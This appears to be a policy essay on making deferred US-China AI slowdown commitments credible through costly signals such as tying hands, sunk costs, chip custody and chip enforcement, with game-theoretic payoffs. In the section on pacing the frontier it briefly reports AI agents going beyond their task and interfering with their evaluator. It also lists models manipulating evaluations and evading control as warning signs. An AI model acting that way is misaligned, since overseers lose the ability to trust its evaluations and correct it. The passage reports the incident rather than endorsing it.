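# Tying hands and sinking costs to make deferred AI commitments credible

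## Deferred AI commitments and why rivals doubt them

A deferred AI commitment is a promise that a state makes now to restrain its development of artificial intelligence later, once an agreed event occurs. The promise requires almost no sacrifice at signing, so it is easier to sign than an immediate limit but harder to believe. Rival governments know that the obligation begins just when the state would gain most from breaking it. Scholars of international relations study two ways to make a promise more believable: tying hands, where a state arranges to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its word, and sinking costs, where it gives up something of value up front.

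Two rival states might sign an agreement today that requires neither to change anything immediately. Each promises to slow specified kinds of AI development, such as training models above a certain size, once AI systems do an agreed share of all AI research, say half. Reaching that share is the trigger. A state reneges if it breaks the promise when it falls due, openly or in secret. It might renege modestly, by running one oversized training job in a concealed facility. In a breakout, which is more drastic, the state decides to abandon the agreement and build the forbidden capability as fast as it can. Breakout time runs from that decision until the state has the capability.

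Compute means the specialized chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are files that an insider can copy, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Inspectors can count the chips because they are physical objects.

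AI research is the work of improving AI, such as writing the code that trains models, running experiments and deciding which ideas to pursue. As AI systems take over this work, better models help produce still better ones. In an idealized case where AI does a share *s* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed, research moves 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is twice as fast when AI does half the work, five times at 80 percent and twenty times at 95 percent. Real research would not follow this curve so neatly, because experiments still need compute and the remaining human tasks may grow. But the calculation suggests that a state would gain far more by cheating late in the process than early.

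### Why a state would promise now and pay later

An immediate slowdown would weaken the leading state's position now. After agreeing with President Xi Jinping in September 2026 on an alert system for AI incidents, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the ChinaTechNews.com report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A deferred promise doesn't affect the leading state's position until its trigger is met. It also lets the trailing state keep catching up, whereas an immediate freeze would lock in its disadvantage.

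Governments also disagree about the danger. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that the technology must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). Two such governments can sign the same commitment for different reasons if it takes effect only when AI reaches a set threshold. One might sign because it expects AI to stall before then and thinks it is giving up nothing, while the other expects AI to reach the threshold soon and wants protection. Deferral appeals less to a government that expects AI to automate research and sees no harm in that, because it would be promising to slow down just as the benefits arrived.

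Any agreement to slow AI faces a problem of trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that Washington may lose its advantage in the most consequential technology of the century if American laboratories slow down while China continues at full speed. Beijing, in turn, has every reason to defect if it restrains Chinese developers while believing that American laboratories are secretly advancing. Restraint is therefore rational for either side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who formerly chaired Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, does not expect the two governments to develop trust in each other.

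When an agreement takes effect immediately, a common way to manage distrust is for each side to start with small steps, watch whether the other follows, and stop if it does not. Under a deferred agreement, neither side has any compliance to watch before the trigger is met. In the meantime, a government that means to keep its word and one that means to break it behave alike, since both go on developing AI as the agreement allows. The first real test comes when the stakes are highest, and a state could escape its obligation without openly breaking it by insisting that the trigger has not been met.

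### The power shift and type shift problems

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, February 2026), which describes two difficulties relevant to deferred AI commitments, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the state will uphold. In game theory, adversaries believe a promise because keeping it would be rational for the state when the choice arises, so sincerity at signing is not enough.

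The power shift problem concerns the size of the costs. A signal or penalty that a state arranges today may not work once that state has powerful AI and far more power over others, for two reasons. First, a government's present conduct may reveal little about what it would do once other states could no longer hold it in check. Second, incentives that look substantial now may become too small to matter. If AI brings massive economic growth, a sum that is very large today could seem trivial. In the two-state agreement, a fine fixed at signing could become a weaker deterrent as the trigger approaches, while the gain from reneging grows.

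The type shift problem arises because a state's intentions can change. In formal models of signaling, each state has a "type", a set of characteristics that rivals cannot observe. The relevant one here is whether the state would want to renege when the trigger fires. The models generally assume that types stay fixed, but in practice officials leave office and those who remain change their aims. A signal that would convince a rival if types were fixed may therefore fail. Patell and Guest add that power itself may change a state's type. An adversary may expect American preferences to turn aggressive as dominance comes within reach, and it may assume the worst by default because no official has ever held power on that scale.

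Present-day diplomacy shows a milder version of this problem. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who see fresh American curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting political dynamics in Washington as tests of a fragile détente between the two countries. A deferred commitment would have to survive such changes until its trigger fires. A larger penalty helps only if it is still large enough to deter a government with quite different aims, which is why Patell and Guest hold that a credible commitment must deal with both problems.

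Patell and Guest, however, were writing about a different promise, that of American restraint after the United States has gained a decisive strategic advantage. This means that it could get its way by every form of power, military or otherwise, and could keep that position permanently. The United States would promise not to use this advantage to threaten its adversaries' survival, so that they have less reason to start a preventive war. Patell and Guest do not consider the option of forgoing superintelligence altogether, which they leave out of scope. Applying their two problems to a triggered slowdown is therefore an adaptation, and some of the difficulties become larger or smaller as a result.

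The power shift may be smaller if the trigger comes early enough, before either state has a decisive lead. A state that reneges then still has to win the race it has restarted, and its rival can resume development in reply. Uncertainty also helps. Patell and Guest note that adversaries may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would want to use it, so modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from war. In a slowdown agreement, such doubts also weaken the temptation to renege, because a government unsure that racing ahead would bring dominance has less reason to break its word.

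Secrecy makes these promises harder to believe, because a government might continue a forbidden training program for months without its rival's knowledge, whereas an attempt to destroy another country's sovereignty would be hard to miss. If both sides have made the promise, each also has a reason to cheat first because it fears the other will cheat. Even in the case they consider, where only one side makes the promise, Patell and Guest think credible commitment is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will obtain the new capabilities, though it may become achievable with both considerable policy effort and technical breakthroughs.

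### How near the trigger may be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two assessments in November 2026 that bear on the trigger. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured time horizons, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot had shown that length doubling every four months, and in the update, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

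For the other assessment, METR's researchers had a high level of access to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz, a commentator who thinks the outcome could well be catastrophic, adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their own successors, less than a year away.

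For two states trying to write a trigger, the range of speedup estimates matters as much as the central estimate. If automation explains the whole speedup and capabilities improve in proportion to the amount of research done, the idealized formula implies that a speedup of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to AI doing between just under a quarter and two thirds of the work. A trigger set at one half might have fired already, or might still be some way off. The definition of research matters just as much, because the threshold would be much nearer if the states counted coding hours than if they gave weight to choosing what to investigate.

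A rival would also want to see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but it reported that much of the redacted material had multiple plausible interpretations. A Chinese government asked to accept an American evaluator's measurement with this much evidence withheld from the public would have good grounds to refuse, as would an American government asked to accept a similar measurement from China.

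If the threshold is close, the type shift problem eases a little, because fewer elections and changes of mind can happen between signing and the due date. The two states would also have less time to put any penalty in place.

### From pacing AI to agreeing when to brake

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up, though progress would still seem fast. One of the two reasons Amodei gave was that AI progress had accelerated sharply since roughly the summer. Wagman reports that Amodei also cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Amodei wants action inside the leading companies, then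 among companies and governments, and ultimately worldwide, including China.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more critical, pointing out that Amodei's own company is winning the race it proposes to slow and asking whether the industry should police itself. Officials in Beijing could raise a similar objection to an American proposal for an immediate slowdown. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken toward them. Domestic legislation of that kind would leave the international part of the plan undone.

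Wagman considers the international part by far the hardest, and thinks the rest may depend on it. Wagman argues that governments should negotiate when to slow or pause AI development, rather than how fast it may move. They would agree in advance on warning signs that developers are approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards can keep up. When those signs appeared, specified development steps would slow or pause before anyone reached the capability. The first sign Wagman lists is rapid growth in how much AI research AI performs autonomously. The others include increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate evaluations, sharp movement toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual increases in compute use, and practices that make it harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing.

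Wagman's proposed brake is effectively a deferred commitment, and the two-state agreement is a version of it with a single trigger. Wagman wants the brake to apply early because intervention may come too late once a model can replicate itself or evade control. Using several signs would make it harder for a state to avoid the trigger by manipulating one measurement, but it would also give the parties more to dispute. Amodei's plan for independent evaluators inside companies could supply some of the technical means of verification, but Wagman observes that it would not settle how Washington knows what Beijing is doing. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and so aims to make cheating detectable enough, and harmful enough to the cheater, that compliance becomes the rational choice. Compliance would then depend heavily on whether that harm is enough to deter whichever government is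 in power when the brake applies.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they established a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House published the American terms in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which closely match on the incident channel and on the dialogue's purpose, "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither statement sets a limit on AI development or a threshold at which a limit would begin.

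The channel is loosely defined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what notice each side would give the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw its working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability more durable. A trigger would need some such channel, at least so that one side could notify the other that the trigger had fired.

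Before the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The clearest result on AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leave the scope uncertain because he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major military operations. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that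 neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The Chinese account is even more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the article gives no specific measures and does not mention the military understanding. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on guardrails, but neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's account supports that. None of these accounts describes a promise to slow AI development, now or at any later threshold.

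Competition over compute continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Bessent said afterward that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, and that the contest for AI supremacy would not affect the military understanding. Trump and Xi still have to settle import duties and the tariff truce, and are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

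## Tying hands, sinking costs and the evidence on each

Tying hands and sinking costs are costly signals, actions that convey a state's intentions because an insincere state would have too much to lose by taking them. Most scholarship on them concerns threats to go to war, and its lessons apply only partly to promises of restraint.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, set out the distinction that most later work relies on. Leaders tie their hands when they create costs that they will suffer only if they later fail to follow through on a threat or commitment. They sink costs when they incur them at the outset, for example by mobilizing troops. Fearon's main example of tying hands is the audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down. For example, a president who publicly vows to defend an ally may lose an election for abandoning it. Scholars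 also apply the idea to foreign audiences, such as allies who stop relying on a state that has broken its word.

Money already spent is gone whether the leader fights or backs down, so it doesn't change which the leader prefers when challenged. It only gives the rival some evidence of how much the leader cares. Tying hands changes the leader's preference by adding a penalty for backing down. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this difference between signaling and commitment, which scholars had often muddled. The difference matters a great deal for a deferred promise, because evidence about today's government loses its value if another government takes office before the trigger fires, whereas a penalty could still deter the successor from breaking the promise.

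Fearon analyzed each signal as a game and derived two results about equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. The first is that leaders never bluff, meaning they never send a signal and then fail to respond when challenged. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why this holds for tied hands. A resolved leader loses nothing by tying hands and would send the largest signal available, so a limited signal reveals weakness. A bluffer would have to copy the largest signal and risk the full penalty for backing down.

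Fearon's second result is that leaders do better on average by tying hands, though this creates a greater risk of war. A leader whose hands are tied is penalized only for backing down, while sunk money is lost even if the rival gives way at once. The risk of war rises because a leader who faces a heavy penalty for retreating will fight if the rival does not yield. In a slowdown agreement, tied hands would instead hold a state to restraint, and the corresponding danger is that it keeps to the slowdown while its rival secretly races ahead.

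Fearon acknowledged the puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffs in the games does not seem to operate in every real crisis. Reich, a political scientist at Yale, has since proposed a rival theory in which resolved states use neither sunk costs nor audience costs, and other countries see investment in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation.

### When one act does both

Troop mobilization, the usual example of sinking costs, also ties a state's hands. Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that a state must pay for mobilization whatever happens, but that the extra troops also raise its chance of winning, which makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down. Slantchev found it hard to think of purely sunk costs in a military crisis, but suggested that exercises far from the potential war zone might qualify.

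In Slantchev's model, one state holds a territory that another may want. Only the potential challenger knows how much it values the territory. The holder decides how much to spend on its forces, the challenger sees this and decides how much to spend on its own, and each can then fight or give in. If striking first brings no advantage, a state that mobilizes *m*₁ against its rival's *m*₂ wins with probability *m*₁/(*m*₁ + *m*₂). Mobilizing three times as much as the rival therefore gives a 75% chance of winning.

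When spending affects the odds in this way, Fearon's first result no longer holds, and bluffing can occur in equilibrium. Peace may require more military spending than war would. Two states may also mobilize so much that both come to prefer war to giving in.

An AI commitment could have similar side effects. Suppose a government builds a large, well-guarded data center to show that it is ready for international inspection. The data center would also be useful in a breakout, so a rival has to consider what the government bought as well as how much it spent.

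### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that Fearon's two signals differ both in when a state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later conduct. A state incurs sunk costs at the time of the signal, whatever it does later, and incurs tied-hands costs in the future, only if it fails to follow through. Quek named the other two combinations installment costs and reducible costs.

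Installment costs are costs the state will pay later whatever it does. When the United States builds a base for nuclear weapons in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost, while guarding the base and maintaining the weapons are installment costs. Quek cites a US Defense Department figure of $384 million in total for building specialized storage inside existing local airbases, and estimates that one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year to maintain. At that rate, maintaining a single base would cost more than all of the construction after about a year and a half.

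Quek argues that a rival may discount installment costs because they lie in the future and the state may stop paying them. If the state can stop, it may need to tie its hands to make the payments believable. For example, if a government backed an AI commitment by promising to fund ten years of inspections, the funding would also be a deferred promise that rivals could doubt.

Reducible costs are costs that a state pays immediately but can recover, wholly or partly, if it does what it said it would. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters cost money now but reduce the losses if war comes, which makes the threat to fight more believable. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced the evacuation of military dependents from the American base at Guantanamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American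 hospitals to prepare for casualties. According to Quek, that report was among the key intelligence that the Soviet leader Khrushchev received just before deciding to propose a peaceful settlement.

In these examples the state recovers its costs by fighting. Patell and Guest reverse the idea for promises of restraint, so that the state recovers its costs by not using its power against others. A security deposit works the same way, since the tenant gets it back by leaving the apartment undamaged.

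### Where the AI devices fit

A state could attach costs to a deferred AI commitment in four ways: placing assets in the custody of a third party, building infrastructure that each side can cut off, installing enforcement in AI chips, or opening its AI programs to its rival early. The table classifies them by Quek's four kinds of cost.

| | The state pays whatever it does | Payment depends on whether it keeps its promise |
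|---|---|---|
| Paid at the outset | Sunk costs: secrets disclosed through early transparency; money spent on developing enforcement chips or building shared infrastructure | Reducible costs: assets in custody that the owner cannot use until it has kept its promise |
| Paid later | Installment costs: continuing inspections; upkeep of shared infrastructure; any loss of chip performance | Tied-hands costs: assets in custody that the owner can use until a breach; access to shared infrastructure; chips that shut down after a breach |

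Custody appears in two cells because the kind of signal it sends depends largely on whether the owner can still use what it hands over. A state that deposits money it can't recover for years bears a reducible cost. If it houses its AI chips in a neutral country and keeps using them remotely, it gives up little at signing and loses the chips only if it breaks the agreement, so this is closer to tying hands.

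Infrastructure that each side can cut off works mainly by tying hands, since a state that reneges loses a service it has come to need. Building that infrastructure sinks costs, and running it adds installment costs if a purely national system would have been cheaper. Early transparency sinks an unusual kind of cost, since a state that later breaks its promise still cannot take back the secrets its rival has learned. Transparency does not itself penalize a breach, but it can make cheating easier to detect and so make other penalties more likely.

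Enforcement built into chips is the hardest device to classify. Designing the chips is a sunk cost and running them more slowly is an installment cost, while a chip that stops working after a breach imposes a tied-hands cost. A chip that cannot carry out the forbidden training would amount to foreclosure, which makes a breach physically impossible, or nearly so, instead of penalizing it. Patell and Guest treat foreclosure as an especially strong form of tying hands. Its advantage over the other devices is that nobody needs to estimate how much the state would mind a penalty.

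In 2023, CSET, a technology and security research center at Georgetown University, applied the same four mechanisms to AI more generally. It gives public examples of tying hands, such as policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and commitments to test AI models. It lists licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, and long-term verification and tools to account for AI chips in data centers as installment costs. Its reducible costs include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings are easier to understand.

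CSET classifies verification and chip accounting as installment costs, as the table does with continuing inspections. The two differ on tying hands, because CSET's examples depend on an audience that minds when a government breaks its word, whereas the AI devices in the table rely on the threat of a material loss. Some of CSET's other examples would do little to make a deferred promise credible. An interpretable model is as useful to a government that reneges as to one that keeps its word, so investing in one gives no extra reason to comply. A licensing law has a related weakness, since a later government can repeal it and end the cost.

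CSET also warns that private firms lead much AI innovation and may have interests that conflict with their home countries'. With any of these devices, if the government signs the promise but a company loses the chips or reveals its secrets, the government may bear only part of the loss. A rival would want to know who bears the rest and whether that party has any say in the decision to renege.

### Promising restraint instead of threatening force

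Fearon, Slantchev and Quek mostly considered states that want to convince others they will fight, whereas a state that promises to slow AI development needs to convince others it will hold back. Yoder calls the second task reassurance and argues that it is systematically harder than signaling resolve.

One reason is that growing power makes a state's threats more believable but its cooperation less so. A rising state that is willing to fight today will probably be even more willing once it is stronger. A rising state with hostile aims, however, has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, since early aggression would provoke others to block its rise. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, whose cooperation with American-led institutions left observers unsure whether it shared American goals or wanted to avoid containment while its economy grew. Similarly, a state approaching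 the AI trigger might behave well because it sincerely wants to slow down, or because it wants to keep its rival calm until a breakout could succeed.

For related reasons, Patell and Guest reject sunk costs as a sign of restraint. Suppose a government could win its rival's trust by destroying a billion dollars' worth of chips. A sincere government would gain a safer slowdown, while one planning to break out would gain time and perhaps lasting dominance, so it would be willing to pay at least as much. The rival therefore could not tell from the destroyed chips which kind of government it faced. Installment costs fail too, because the insincere government would pay them while it waited.

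That argument is strongest where success brings a decisive strategic advantage. If the trigger comes early, cheating would bring a smaller and less certain gain, so a large sunk cost might still deter some governments from signing in bad faith. It would not restrain a government that was sincere when it paid but later changed its mind.

Reassurance is also riskier for a sincere state than making threats. Building up an army to show resolve makes a state stronger, but disarming to show peaceful intentions makes it more vulnerable, both to the state it wants to reassure and to others. Yoder argues that an arms control agreement has to favor the other side to be a convincing signal, because a hostile state would also gladly sign one that improved its own position. Signing an evenly balanced AI agreement would therefore reveal little about either party. An American government might also hesitate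 to give up chips or secrets if that left it exposed to countries outside the agreement, even if it sincerely meant to keep its promise to China.

The remaining difficulty Yoder raises is that others may not know which issue motivates a signal. China's claims in the South China Sea might reflect an interest in local resources and national identity, or an ambition to control trade routes that the United States considers vital. A government that opened its data centers to inspectors might want an AI slowdown, or it might want relief from export controls on chips, in which case its cooperation could end when the trade dispute did.

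Audience costs, the most familiar way of tying hands, are much weaker when a leader promises restraint. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Yoder expects the same wherever the public is hawkish. Foreign audiences could help only if the state had allies whose loss would hurt it, and if those allies had other potential partners and disapproved of the breach. Allies who fear the same rival might welcome it.

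Fearon's model generally favors tying hands, but he doubted that leaders could do so over long periods. Leaders and circumstances change, and a promise about the distant future is tied less closely to a particular politician than a threat made during a crisis. He thought that sunk costs might be the only feasible signal in such cases. Patell and Guest reject sunk costs for AI restraint, but tying hands may still work there because Fearon's doubt applies mainly to political penalties. A third party that holds a state's chips can withhold them from any government that reneges, including one that never made the promise. This is a strong reason to prefer material penalties to public pledges, provided that the penalty is still large enough when the commitment is triggered.

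Yoder thinks reassurance is possible. Formal models suggest that even when power is shifting, states with compatible aims can reveal enough about those aims to avoid all-out preventive war, though costly conflict short of war may remain. The state receiving the assurances can help by taking limited precautions whatever the other side does, because a hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly.

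### Evidence from experiments

In December 2017, Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Every respondent read that Country X was threatening Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one kind of cost and one of three amounts on a scale from 0 ("costless") to 10 ("extremely costly"). Those in the reducible-cost group, for example, read that X had incurred a cost and would recover all of it if it carried out its threat, but none of it otherwise. Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

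| Kind of cost | No cost (0) | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs raised the average rating by 0.85 points and high tied-hands costs raised it by 0.46. High installment costs raised it by 0.35, which is small enough to be due to chance. For all three, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost. Even low reducible costs raised the rating, by 0.93 points, and high ones raised it by 1.84.

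The experiment looks encouraging for custody, the device that relies most on reducible costs. It gives better evidence that these costs work, and that small penalties do little, than that custody would outperform other ways of punishing a breach. The threats in the no-cost column were in substance identical, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, which suggests that the wording of each description affected the answers. Reducible costs had the lowest of these ratings, and at the high level they scored 4.95, almost the same as the 4.91 for tied hands.

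Quek's respondents also knew exactly where each cost stood on a fixed scale. A government judging an AI deposit faces the power shift problem, because it must guess how large the deposit will seem years later. A cost that seems like a 10 at signing could seem like a 2 when the commitment is triggered. In Quek's data, a tied-hands cost of 2 made a threat no more credible than a cost of zero.

Officials would assess a Chinese or American promise, so results from ordinary Americans may not apply. Quek points to survey experiments by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), which found that both sinking costs and tying hands can make a threat more credible. A highly elite group in those experiments responded much as a national sample did, which makes public samples more defensible, but only for studying threats.

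Three earlier experiments, reported in Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, gave less support to sinking costs. Quek randomly gave some players more reason than others to stand firm. These high-resolve players were more likely to sink costs, as Fearon's theory predicts, but their opponents were just as likely to yield without the signal as with it, even though the cost was large enough in theory to separate resolved players from bluffers. Costless threats worked surprisingly well, deterring 51 percent of recipients online and 56 percent in a laboratory at MIT.

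A government could thus send a costly signal that it considers convincing and still fail to persuade its rival. CSET recommends trying out costly signals in tabletop exercises and in discussions with allies and competitor nations. Such discussions could show what would make an AI commitment persuasive to Beijing or Washington before either government hands over chips or reveals secrets.

The evidence on promises of restraint is more limited and less consistent. Experiments by Levy and colleagues (2015) and by Quek (2017) suggested that audience costs can support assurances. Yoder reports that Takei and Paolino (2023) failed to replicate them. He adds that both original experiments simulated an acute crisis in which the assurance accompanied a threat, rather than a long effort to show peaceful intentions. Patell and Guest, however, cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) which concluded that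 audience costs can make assurances credible. They also cite Cebul and colleagues (2021) for the point that a reputation for restraint makes an assurance more believable.

Even if Takei's newer result is right, voters who punish a leader for breaking an assurance in an ordinary dispute might not punish one if breaking it would give their country lasting superiority in AI. A reputation for restraint might help more when an agreement is signed than when its obligations begin, because no government has a record of holding back when it could automate most AI research. None of these experiments tested a promise whose obligations begin only after a technological threshold is crossed, or a penalty such as the loss of compute.

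### What governments do in practice

Historical evidence also raises doubts about whether governments use these signals much. Quek cites Trachtenberg (2012), who examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. Quek also cites Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), who studied hand-tying and sunk costs in nuclear alliances, as part of a body of research with mixed evidence on whether costly signals are effective.

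Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to *Untied Hands*, goes further and argues that states mostly avoid tying their hands. Leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they give up some credibility to keep the freedom to stay out. According to Reiter, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough for its signatories to argue that staying out of a war does not violate it. When leaders do tie their hands, they do so as loosely as they can. Reiter thinks they are more likely to sink costs, which makes a commitment more credible without limiting their later choices.

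Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, seem to contradict that last point. They reviewed the mainstream literature's examples of sinking costs and found almost no clear-cut cases. States typically prefer to spend the money on something useful, such as improving their chances of victory or paying some of the costs of war in advance. Much of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. Reiter counts any costly action a state takes before others challenge its commitment, such as a military buildup, whereas Altman and Quek look for spending that isn't useful in these other ways.

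However sinking costs is defined, governments prefer spending that also brings them some other benefit. This preference works much better for threats than for restraint, because weapons make a threat both more believable and easier to carry out, while investments that strengthen a state in AI also make it more capable of a breakout. Governments would probably resist destroying chips or handing over secrets only to show commitment. They might more readily accept custody of their chips if they could keep using them, or shared infrastructure if it provided a service they already wanted.

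Reiter limits the argument to commitments to go to war, and expects states to tie their hands more readily where they value credibility more than flexibility. Governments may be less wary of binding themselves to an AI slowdown, because an unwanted slowdown would not kill millions of people the way an unwanted nuclear war would. They would still fear being the only side to slow down. The definition of the trigger in a deferred commitment would be an obvious place for the kind of flexible language that Reiter finds in alliance treaties.

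Chip enforcement would test this reluctance most directly, because it would automate part of the decision. Reiter finds that states do not give computers the power to start a war, and holds that even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which others have called a doomsday machine, did not do so. A chip that wrongly stopped a training run would cause far less harm, and governments might tolerate that much automation. But they would want a way to switch enforcement off if the other side cheated, and a government that could do this on its own could also do it to renege.

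## Calculating how large the cost must be

A penalty deters a state from reneging only if the state would lose more from the penalty than it would gain by reneging. Patell and Guest work out what this requires in a set of small games, adapted partly from Fearon's, with one game for each of Quek's four kinds of cost. The games concern a state that might use a decisive strategic advantage against its rival, but with small changes they also fit a state that might renege when the trigger fires.

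### The game and its payoffs

One state makes the promise and its rival decides whether to trust it. The promising state is either sincere, in which case it gains nothing by reneging, or insincere. It knows its own type, while the rival knows only the odds. Four quantities decide what happens:

- *V* is what an insincere state gains by reneging, here 60.
- *m* is the cost the state attaches to its promise.
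- *c* is what a conflict costs each side, here 20.
- *L* is what the rival loses if it trusts a state that then reneges, here 100. (Patell and Guest write it as V_B.)

The values 60, 20 and 100 are illustrative and do not describe any real government. The units are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes matter.

The game has three steps:

1. The promising state, knowing its type, chooses *m*, which may be zero.
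2. The rival sees *m* and either trusts the promise or starts a conflict, which ends the game.
3. If the rival has trusted the promise, the trigger fires and the promising state keeps its word or reneges.

In the original, conflict means a preventive war. For a slowdown agreement, it might instead mean that the rival refuses to sign and races ahead, which is expensive and dangerous for both sides. A kept promise has a payoff of zero for everyone, and the other payoffs are gains or losses relative to that.

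Aarne and Petrie (2025) offer one way to make *V* concrete in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They ask how much a defection would raise a state's chance of winning the AI race. If winning is worth 300 and a secret head start raises the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, the head start is worth 75. If cheating also brings back dangers that the agreement had reduced, and the cheater values that loss at 15, *V* is 60. An agreement that left less room for a head start would lower *V*, and therefore the penalty that the parties need.

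If the rival puts the chance of reneging at *x*, it expects to lose *xL* by trusting the promise and is certain to lose *c* in a conflict. It therefore trusts the promise when *x* is at most *c*/*L*, or 20 percent. Every insincere state reneges when its promise has no cost attached, so the rival accepts a bare promise only if it thinks the chance that the other government is insincere is at most 20 percent. Tying hands and sinking costs matter when the rival's doubts are greater than that.

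The table shows the promising state's payoffs after it chooses to take on each kind of cost. A state that chooses *m* = 0 and then faces conflict loses *c*.

| Kind of cost | The rival starts a conflict | The state keeps its promise | An insincere state reneges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | −*c* | 0 | *V* − *m* |
| Reducible | −*c* − *m* | 0 | *V* − *m* |
| Sunk | −*c* − *m* | −*m* | *V* − *m* |
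| Installment | −*c* | −*m* | *V* − *m* |

The last column is the same in every row. What distinguishes the four is whether a state that keeps its promise also pays.

### Tying hands and reducible costs

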